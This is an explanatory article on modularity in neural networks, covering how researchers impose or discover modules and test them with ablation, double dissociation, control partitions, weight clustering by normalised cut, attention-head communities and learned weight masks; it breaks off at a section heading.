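# Imposed and discovered modularity in neural networks

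## What a module is, and how to tell whether it has one role

Modularity in a neural network is the degree to which the network divides into parts with separate roles. Each such part is called a module, which is a group of units or parameters that someone treats as one thing. People are interested in modules largely for practical reasons. If one part of a network held all its knowledge of viruses and nothing else, an engineer could examine that part by itself, replace it, or delete it and keep using the rest.

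In imposed modularity, the architecture, training procedure or training objective fixes in advance which units belong together. In discovered modularity, an investigator searches for groups of units in a network trained without such constraints. In both cases, researchers still have to show that a group does one job, which is harder than dividing the units into groups.

### Units, weights and features

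A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training starts them at random values and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The training procedure uses the gradient, a list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, to determine which way to move them. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so different internal arrangements that produce the same outputs have the same loss.

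Many of the experiments below use language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of these models are transformers, which alternate between attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, while MLP blocks are plain layers of units that work on one token at a time.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as an edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own unit. Neuroscientists jokingly call such a cell a "grandmother neuron", because it would fire only at the thought of one's grandmother. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for studying brains and artificial networks, list a few real cases in artificial networks, including a unit that tracks the sentiment of a text and another that detects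 aeroplanes. Such units are called monosemantic, while many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has units. Each feature gets a pattern of activation spread over many units, which can be pictured as a direction in space. A layer of 100 units has only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and these are good enough if only a few features are active at once. When features share units, no division of the units into modules will give each feature a module of its own. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that a strict division also reduces the number of features a layer can hold. The number of nearly perpendicular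 directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a layer of 100 units has room for roughly e^(100c) of them, where c is a small constant that depends on how much overlap one tolerates. Four fully separate modules of 25 units have room for about 4 × e^(25c) in total.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to undo superposition. It reads a layer's activations *a*, turns them into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and rebuilds *a* from *z*. Its loss adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *z*, which cannot be negative. The penalty drives most entries to zero on any given input, and investigators hope that each remaining entry stands for one feature. They can then sort these learned features, instead of raw units, into modules. These features need checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025),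 a position paper on false discoveries in the field, cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers with random weights.

Ablation means switching off part of a network, or replacing its output with something uninformative, to see what fails. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion, and most of the tests described below depend on it.

### Structure and function

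People use the word "modular" for two different properties. Structural modularity is about connections. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system as one whose subsystems have strong connections inside them and weak connections to each other. A standard way to put a number on this, which Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, set out, is

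Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of connections unit i has, m is the total number of connections, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups, minus the fraction expected if connections were random but each unit kept the same number of connections. Without the subtraction, putting every unit into one group would give the highest score.

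Real weights vary in size, and clusterability measures take this into account. Golechha and colleagues use the share of a layer's total squared weight that lies within groups, which is about 1/k for a random split into k equal groups. Computing this share doesn't require running the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) states that its own definition uses only the learned weights, not the data or the activations.

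A network is functionally modular if different groups of units do different things, as shown by interventions on the groups. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity, using a network small enough to control completely. It had two halves of 100 units each, and each half saw one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the two digits had the same parity. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that were present. The network's structural modularity is then Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is at most 0.5.

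The halves specialised only when there were very few connections between them. On two of three measures, specialisation barely increased until Q passed 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections are present. The third measure rose earlier, but not substantially before about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, some 18 per cent of the cross-connections are present and a diagram of the network would still look clearly divided, yet there was little or no specialisation. This is only one toy task, but it was chosen because it splits neatly, which makes the result a bigger problem for inferring function from wiring.

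Functional modules need not form visible blocks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, several kinds of reasoning depend on different sets of units, which overlap little but lie in the same middle and late layers.

### How much the designer fixes

He et al. distinguish methods that specify modules in the architecture from methods that encourage modules to form during training. The methods can be ordered more finely by how much the designer decides before training.

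At minimum, a designer can fix only the wiring. Béna and Goodman join two halves of a network by a thin connection and let training decide what each half does. A designer can also add a term to the loss, as Golechha and colleagues do. They cut layers into equal blocks before training, then reward the network for keeping its weight inside the blocks, without specifying what a block should do. In the usual mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The designers fix the experts and push the router to use them evenly, but leave the experts' subjects open.

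Further along, the designer decides which data trains which part. In gradient routing, an engineer labels some of the training data and lets that data update only a chosen region of the network. At the far end, the designer fixes the meaning of each unit. A concept bottleneck for identifying birds might have one unit for "red beak" and another for "webbed feet", each trained on human labels, and the network would have to compute its final answer from these units alone.

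Each step along this line requires more knowledge of the problem. Amer and Maul point out that splitting a problem into meaningful subproblems is usually difficult, because people turn to neural networks for problems they understand poorly. But a designer who assigns a role to a module can then check whether the module performs it. If the designer fixes only the wiring, an investigator has to guess the role from the network's behaviour and then test the guess, ideally on fresh data.

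### Three questions for a clean module

A module is semantically clean if it holds all of its assigned content, holds little else, and can be removed without destroying the network's other abilities. A module assigned French would fail the first condition if the network could still manage French without it, and the second if it also held a fair amount of Spanish or arithmetic. Leakage occurs when information or an ability ends up in a unit or module that was not meant to hold it.

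In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) describe an ideal close to this definition, in which every subtask is necessary for the whole, only one group of units carries out each subtask, and that group does nothing else. They treat this ideal as a prototype against which to measure real networks, which is sensible because a network can match it more or less closely.

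The question about removal matters even when a module seems to hold only French, because other abilities may depend on it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) picked out the 2 per cent of MLP units in each of three language models that most favoured computer code over English, Spanish and Chinese text, and set their activations to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, written in English, fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they silenced the same number of randomly chosen units. One can describe this as a code module that also holds some mathematics, or as mathematical reasoning that uses machinery for code. Under either description, an engineer who deleted these units to remove the ability to code would also lose some of the model's mathematical ability.

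### Running a module alone, and switching it off

Two interventions follow from the definition. In the first, the experimenter switches off all but one module in a layer. If the network still performs a task, the remaining module is sufficient for that task. In the second, the experimenter switches off only that module. If performance on the task collapses, the module is necessary for it.

A module can hold everything about French and still fail a sufficiency test, because it needs other modules to prepare its input or turn its output into words. Several modules can also pass the test at once. In a version of the language model GPT-2 that they had not trained for modularity, Golechha and colleagues found many test items that at least three of the four groups could each solve alone, so being sufficient for those items did not make any group special.

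Redundancy distorts the test of necessity in the opposite direction. Suppose modules A and B can both do the job. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so an incautious investigator concludes that the ability lies in neither. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar form of self-repair in language models, where other components partly make up for the loss after an ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this as overdetermination, meaning that several pathways would each be enough. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a module lacks an ability, but it is good evidence that deleting the module would not remove the ability, which is what one wants to know for some purposes.

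The simplest way to turn a module off is to replace its activations with zeros. But if a unit's activation is near 10 on every normal input, later layers have never received a zero from it. Their errors may then come from the abnormal value as well as from the loss of information, which is what the investigator meant to measure. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the first effect spoofing and the second deletion. It adds that a replacement outside the normal range causes no spoofing if later computation treats it the same way as the original.

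Two common alternatives keep activations closer to normal. Mean ablation replaces the unit's activation with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another input. But as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both remove only the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs. If all the inputs are French sentences, the ablation doesn't remove the information that the text is French. Careful experimenters therefore try more than one replacement, as Han and colleagues did, and their results held up.

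### Double dissociation

A drop in one ability after an ablation is hard to interpret without knowing how the other abilities changed. Suppose that switching off a module ruins long division but spares simple addition. This pattern, called a single dissociation, may mean that the module is specific to division, or that division is harder and so any damage affects it first. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports a single dissociation in a network that learned to repeat both real and made-up words. When hidden units were switched off one at a time, repetition of made-up words always suffered somewhat more. No unit had the opposite effect, so the experiment did not support the idea of two separate routes through the network.

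A double dissociation needs a second module with the reverse pattern. Difficulty alone cannot explain it, since one task would have to be both the harder and the easier of the two. Han and colleagues found such a pattern between language and reasoning about the physical world. They identified the units most important for each of 46 tasks and replaced those units' activations with activations from an altered version of the same problem. Ablating units for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 per cent on tasks outside language. Ablating units for physical reasoning lowered accuracy by 16.0 per cent on other physical tasks and by 4.1 per cent on tasks in other domains. The models' writing showed the same pattern, with sound reasoning in broken grammar when language units were ablated and wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences when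 physical reasoning units were ablated.

Even so, a double dissociation separates two modules only on the tasks tested, and the choice of score can change the result. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, fixed their rule before seeing the results. A group of experts counted as a module if ablating it damaged its own ability more than ablating random experts did, and if the worst side effect was at most a third of the intended effect. Their mathematics group passed when they scored the likelihood of the correct solution. When they scored answers as right or wrong, ablating the group damaged general reasoning nearly as much as mathematics, though on test sets as small as 25 problems. Three of the six groups passed on raw effect sizes, but only the Arabic group passed after they allowed for statistical uncertainty.

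### Reading information out of a module

Decoding leaves the network intact. The investigator records a module's activations and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network does not necessarily use it.

Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it to divide work among its units. Armstrong and colleagues could tell from a model's activations which of four academic subject areas a question belonged to, with an accuracy above 85 per cent. To look for units devoted to one subject, they computed the share of each unit's average activity that went to each subject, which would be 25 per cent for a unit with no preference. Among 939,008 units in three models, none gave more than 60 per cent to a single subject. Switching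 off the units that leaned most towards a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points more than a random mask did, but it also lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 3 to 8. Armstrong and colleagues call this result flat. The figures look more like a mild preference, though they are far from showing a separable part.

A strong probe can succeed even on a network that has computed nothing of interest. Béna and Goodman noticed this when they retrained only the final readout of one half of their network to name a digit. Accuracy was excellent, even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained. The state of the 100 units still contained most of the original image, so the new readout could recognise the digit itself. To prevent this, they forced the signal through five units before the readout, which were enough to carry the digit's identity but too few to carry much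 of the image.

### Comparing with a control partition

The numerical results of all these tests, such as "accuracy fell by 20 points", need a baseline. The usual one is a control partition, which is either a random division of the same network or the same division applied to a network not trained for it.

Removing random groups of units shows how much harm comes from losing a given number of them. Hod and colleagues compare each group with 19 random ones of the same size from the same layer, because losing units does more harm in some layers than in others. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) describes models that, after damage to selected units, made picture-naming errors like those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. Damage to random sets of the same size matched the patients just as well in the aggregate,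 so the match was no evidence that the selected units had a special role.

Removing a module should harm its task more than removing a random group of components does, but passing this test doesn't show that the module is specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter most for each of six tasks. For most tasks, removing this set did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. They then compared the harm to a task from removing its own set with the average harm from removing the other five tasks' sets. With one of their two methods for finding the sets, the difference was 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's set did about as much harm on average as removing the task's own. When they used single units instead of whole blocks, removing a task's own set hurt it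 far more than removing the others did, so the result also depends on the size of the components.

Investigators can also use a control network to test whether a method of training for modularity achieved anything. A copy of a network with shuffled weights shows how much of a result comes from the distribution of the weights, and an untrained copy shows how much comes from the architecture alone.

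### A worked example

Suppose an engineer trains a network to recognise handwritten digits, letters and ten kinds of animal. The engineer divides one 400-unit layer into four modules of 100 units, A to D, and adds a penalty to the loss for connections between modules. A twin network has the same size and training data but no penalty. The engineer divides the twin's layer into the same four blocks as a control partition, then switches off one block at a time in each network. The accuracies, all invented, are in per cent.

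| Switched off | Digits | Letters | Animals | Digits (control) | Letters (control) | Animals (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 95 | 91 |
| A | 96 | 92 | 51 | 95 | 91 | 79 |
| B | 95 | 90 | 81 | 96 | 92 | 80 |
| C | 96 | 91 | 80 | 96 | 93 | 53 |
| D | 94 | 90 | 79 | 95 | 90 | 81 |

In the left half of the table, A looks like an animal module. Removing it lowers the score on animals by 39 points, on digits by 2 and on letters by 3, so the worst side effect is well under the limit of one third that Salomone and colleagues use. Removing one of the other modules lowers the score on animals by 10 points on average, 29 fewer than removing A.

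The right half undermines this interpretation. No one trained block C of the twin for a particular role, yet removing it lowers accuracy on animals by 38 points and on each of the other tasks by 2. The twin's gap is 27. A likely reason for the large drop is that both networks recognise animals with a fairly small set of important units, which have to fall in some block. It doesn't matter which letter that block has, since the two networks started from different random weights. The engineer also picked the largest of twelve drops after seeing them all, which makes any division look better.

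A is still necessary for good performance on animals in its own network, but the engineer cannot claim that the penalty produced the specialisation. To support that claim, the engineer would have to train many such pairs from different random starts and find that the gap was reliably larger with the penalty than without it. Golechha and colleagues made this comparison on real networks, and their trained clusters specialised no more than the groups in ordinary networks.

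Module A does not clearly have one role either. With A switched off, the network still names 51 per cent of the animals, compared with 10 per cent by guessing, so other modules hold part of the ability or can compensate for the loss of A. The table also contains no double dissociation, because switching off a module never impairs digits or letters while sparing animals, the task on which the intact network was already weakest.

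## Finding modules by clustering the weights

In the worked example, the engineer defined the four blocks before training. An ordinary network has no predefined blocks, so an investigator has to look for groups of units. The weights are a convenient place to start because reading them requires no data. The usual method treats the network as a graph, splits it where its connections are weakest, and compares the result with splits of scrambled networks.

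### The network as a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* treats a network as a graph in which every unit, including the inputs and outputs, is a node. The edge between two units in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so a strong inhibitory connection counts as much as an equally strong excitatory one. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the output of one filter.

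The aim is to divide the nodes into k groups with little weight running between them. Minimising that weight directly would often just peel off a single weakly connected unit. The normalised cut, or n-cut, avoids this by comparing the weight that leaves each group with the group's total:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the edges between group Xᵢ and the rest of the network. A unit's degree is the sum of its edge weights, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees in the group. Each term is thus the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. The n-cut is 0 if no edges connect the groups, and about k − 1 for a random split into k equal groups.

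Take a network with inputs a and b, hidden units c and d, and outputs e and f. The edges a–c, b–d, c–e and d–f have weight 4, and the edges a–d, b–c, c–f and d–e have weight 1. The hidden units have degree 10 and the others have degree 5. If the groups are {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, each has a volume of 20 and only the four weak edges cross between them, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. If the groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, the volumes are still 20 but the crossing edges weigh 10 in total, so the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.

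### Spectral clustering

No one knows a fast way to find the partition with the lowest n-cut in a large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier, approximate version of the problem. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), and finds the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per unit, that the Laplacian multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. In these k eigenvectors, strongly connected units tend to have similar numbers. The numbers give each unit k coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm groups units that lie close together.

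In the six-unit network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to every unit. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to a, c and e and −1 to b, d and f. As a check, the weighted average of these values over unit a's neighbours is (4 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/5 = 0.6, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The units therefore sit at two points, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and k-means recovers the better of the two partitions above. In real networks the points are scattered, and the algorithm finds a good partition that may not be the best one.

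### Shuffled weights as a baseline

A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones can have a low n-cut regardless of where the large weights are. To control for this, the researchers randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this many times. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of the shuffled versions.

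The six-unit network would fail this test. Each layer has two weights of 4 and two of 1, which can be arranged in six ways, so there are 36 possible arrangements of the network. In six of them, including the original, the best split into two groups has an n-cut of 0.4, the lowest of any arrangement. Although the original looks neatly divided, one shuffle in six is just as clusterable.

### The first results, on pruned networks

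*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) applied the method to networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned the networks by deleting weights in stages while training continued, until 90 per cent were gone. They expected pruning to make the networks more modular because pressure to save connections plausibly causes modularity in biology. They split each network into 4 clusters and compared it with 320 shuffles. Half of the networks also had dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table shows how many networks out of ten had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles.

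| Images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1 | 9 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Those networks classified only about 42 per cent of test images correctly, so they may have learned too little. Even in the most clusterable condition, clothing with dropout, about 43 per cent of a cluster's edge weight left the cluster, compared with 50 per cent in the shuffles. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and it now carries a notice that two later papers supersede it.

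### Larger vision networks

One of those successors, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, raised the number of clusters to 12, cut the number of shuffles to 50, and tested networks before as well as after pruning. On images of digits and clothing, plain networks trained with dropout or with no regularization were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions in every run, pruned or not. Small convolutional networks mostly were not. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably more clusterable than its shuffled versions only with both dropout and pruning.

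The researchers also took six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffles.

| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% |
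| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% |

Every network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the differences are small. In VGG-16, 65 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight leaves the cluster, compared with 68 per cent after shuffling. Some of the smallest differences are statistically clear only because the shuffles' n-cuts vary so little; for ResNet-34, their standard deviation is 0.001. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches. Its shuffles keep those branches, and their n-cuts are nearly as low.

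### Whether training or pruning produces the clusters

The drop in n-cut could come simply from adjusting the weights, from pruning, or from learning something. To separate these causes, the researchers trained plain networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks stayed at chance accuracy. Before pruning, their average n-cut was about 10.3, inside the range for untrained networks. Pruning lowered it to 9.34, but shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 9.33. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

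When trained on only 3,000 noise images, networks without dropout could memorise all the labels. All ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version of their weights, averaging 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. Pruning lowers the n-cut by making the weights sparse. Shuffling preserves that sparsity, so the remaining difference comes from learning.

The memorisation result casts doubt on the idea that clusters correspond to meaningful subtasks. Random labels have no subtasks, yet the reduction relative to shuffles was 4.5 per cent for networks trained on them, compared with 3.3 per cent for similar networks trained on real digits.

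Other experiments varied the structure of the task. When networks had to add two different digits shown side by side and report the last digit of the sum, the n-cut after pruning was 7.9 per cent below that of the shuffles. When the two digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit, the reduction was 1.3 per cent. This fits the idea that separable work produces clusters. With pictures of clothing, however, the two reductions were 4.5 and 4.0 per cent. Mixing digit recognition with a line-counting task also did not lower the n-cut below that of both tasks alone, although the researchers had predicted it would.

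### How to read a low n-cut

If a network has a lower n-cut than copies of it with shuffled weights, that is evidence that learning arranged its large weights into groups. It does not show what any group does or that the groups work separately. Most of the edge weight in VGG-16 still runs between clusters, and Golechha and colleagues describe the clusters of ordinary networks as enmeshed.

The result also depends on the number of clusters. The pruned networks gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters. With 2 clusters, none of the networks trained on digits or clothing was more clusterable than its shuffled versions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) chooses the number of clusters using the largest gap between consecutive sorted eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian.

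A more basic problem is that networks with different n-cuts can compute the same function. If a unit only turns negative values into zero, multiplying its incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged. Doing this to unit c in the six-unit network changes the best partition from {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} to {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. One remedy is to rescale every hidden unit to the same total incoming strength and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. The researchers do this when they train networks to be clusterable, because training could otherwise lower the n-cut by rescaling alone.

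### Whether the clusters do different jobs

Hod and colleagues tested what such clusters do in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They clustered each network's units once by their weights and once by how closely their activations rose and fell together. They then split each cluster by layer and compared the pieces with random sets of units.

When they switched the pieces off, an unusually large number did more damage than almost all the random sets of the same size, but the typical piece did not. In the CIFAR-10 networks, a piece found by clustering the whole network's weights did about half as much damage on average as a random set, and in VGG-16 on ImageNet it did about one and a half times as much. The method therefore finds some important groups along with many that hardly matter.

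Hod and colleagues also checked whether switching off a cluster harmed some classes of image more than others, as switching off a "cat module" should. The clusters tended to be less specific to classes than random sets of units were. The researchers then generated an image to excite all the units in a cluster at once, reasoning that units that detect related things should respond to the same image. Outside the small convolutional networks, most kinds of clustering produced clusters that responded more strongly than random sets did. The units in a cluster therefore seem to detect related visual features, but not to specialize in particular classes.

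A less interesting explanation is that the clusters contain near-copies of the same unit, which would respond to the same images. Hod and colleagues argue that copies cannot fully explain this, because networks trained without dropout or weight penalties should have fewer copies, yet often scored at least as well.

### Grouping units by their inputs and outputs

The methods so far look for units that connect strongly to each other. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino object that units in the same layer of a plain network never connect to each other. They instead group units within a layer that have similar connections to the layers before and after. Their algorithm ignores weights below a threshold and fits a statistical model in which all members of a group have the same probabilities of connecting to each unit in the neighbouring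 layers. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), a related method recovered three independent subnetworks that the researchers had planted in their data, so it can find modules when cleanly separate ones exist.

In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) switched from clustering units by their connections to clustering them by their activity. The method describes each unit by its correlations with every input and output, then repeatedly merges the most similar groups until one remains. In a network that classified digits, one of the four largest groups responded to ink in the shape of a 6, and its activity correlated positively with the output "6" and negatively with "7". The resulting tree contains a clustering for every possible number of groups, but Watanabe concedes that no mathematical criterion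 shows which is best for interpretation.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found that units' inputs and outputs mostly suggest different groups, which is a reason not to put both into one list. They measured the similarity of units in 249 small digit networks in two ways. Upstream measures compare what drives the units, such as whether they respond to the same images. Downstream measures compare what the units affect, such as whether they influence the same outputs. They then chose the groups that maximised Q, the score described earlier, with similarities in place of connections. Different upstream measures gave similar groups, and so did different downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks.

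Lange and colleagues had also expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. Instead, dropout raised Q more than any other setting they tried, while the number of groups hardly changed. Units within a group had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. This may also explain why dropout makes the weights more clusterable. If so, part of that clusterability comes from redundant units rather than from groups with different functions.

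It is less clear whether groups based on activity match those based on weights. Hod and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two in importance or coherence, but two partitions can have similar scores and still group the units differently.

Clusters of activity also need to be compared with those in an untrained network. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) grouped units in three language models by the correlations between their activations and tested how well the groups accounted for how each layer passes on small changes in its input. In the model OLMo, the architecture alone produced groups that looked informative. Even before training, the groups did better than random groups of the same sizes in all 32 layers, and this was the largest effect in any network they examined.

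### Clustering attention heads

Attention heads in a transformer communicate through a shared set of activations, the residual stream, to which every head adds its output. There is no single weight between two heads to use as an edge. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the coupling coefficient instead:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the stream, R is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one mainly writes. Wang compared each of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 with others of the same kind and distance, and kept the 1,051 strongest. The resulting graph split into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five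 of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

To test this community, Wang gave the model random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much better it predicted the repeat. Mean ablation of the whole community removed 94.7 per cent of the improvement, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent. Matching by layer makes this a stricter control than the one in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), which compares groups of heads that are active together with random heads from any layer.

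Ablating the five induction heads alone destroyed only 60.8 per cent of the improvement, so Wang's clustering of the weights had found other heads that also support copying. This result is much stronger evidence of function than a low n-cut, but it covers only one ability and one community, which Wang chose because it contained the known induction heads. The same community includes two of the three heads known for supplying the right name in sentences about two people, so it probably does more than copy repeated text.

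## Finding modules by switching parts off

Wang grouped attention heads by their weights, then tested what one group did. Researchers can also start with a task and look for the parts of the network it depends on. They score each part by its contribution to the task, ablate the highest-scoring fraction, and measure the damage to that task and to others. If the network can still do the other tasks, the ablated parts are a candidate module.

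### Scoring the parts

The direct way to score a unit is to ablate it alone and rerun the model. A large language model has more than a million MLP units, so investigators usually estimate the effect of all of them at once, with a method called attribution patching. They write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the table", which needs the verb "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". The score of unit i is

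sᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the unit's activations on the two prompts, and m is the model's preference for "are" over "is". Suppose a unit's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it by 1 would raise m by 0.2. Its score is 0.4, the amount m should fall if the unit is set to its "key" value while the model reads "keys". This estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, so it has to be checked with a real ablation. The method also gives a score of zero to any unit that is equally active on both prompts, even if the model cannot form any sentence without it.

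Different scoring methods can select different parts. Li and Subramani compared sets of attention heads and MLP blocks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two scoring methods applied to the same task selected sets with an index of only 0.23. Changing the task made less difference than changing the method, as one of those methods selected sets with an index of 0.56 for two different tasks.

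### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for modules among individual weights. They argue that a unit can be a mere wire, which two computations share even though each uses its own weights to drive it. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Every weight gets a number lᵢ, and the mask keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. The mask trains on one subtask with the loss

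L = (loss on the subtask) + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term pushes all the probabilities down, and α controls how strongly. A weight tends to keep a high probability only if the subtask needs it. During training, the procedure uses these probabilities to set each mask value to 0 or 1, because values in between could rescale the weights and so build a new function. After training, the weights with a probability above one half form the module for that subtask.

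Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks specialise, using different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse weights, using the same ones wherever they need the same function. They found some specialisation in networks that added or multiplied two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When only the weights for addition were left, a plain feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

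The researchers found little reuse. In one experiment, the network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. A single adder could have handled both sums, but the networks learned addition separately for each. When the researchers deleted the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell from 100 to 2 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100. In a feedforward network, accuracy after the deletion was 20 per cent on the first sum and 94 per cent on the second. The researchers also tested a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. A new first layer would have been enough for each task, yet the network hardly reused its older weights until it ran out of free ones.

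Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send the two results to different places. Ordinary weights transform data while carrying it, so learning a second adder may be easier than learning to deliver the data unchanged.

The researchers also used masks to find weights devoted to single classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained a mask on every class except one, accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had not found class-specific clusters of units, but they had grouped units without reference to the classes, whereas training a mask in this way targets class-specific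 weights directly.

Learning a mask is a kind of training, so it can find a subnetwork that can do the subtask but that the intact network does not rely on. Deleting the module and testing what remains, as in the experiment with two sums, guards against this.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

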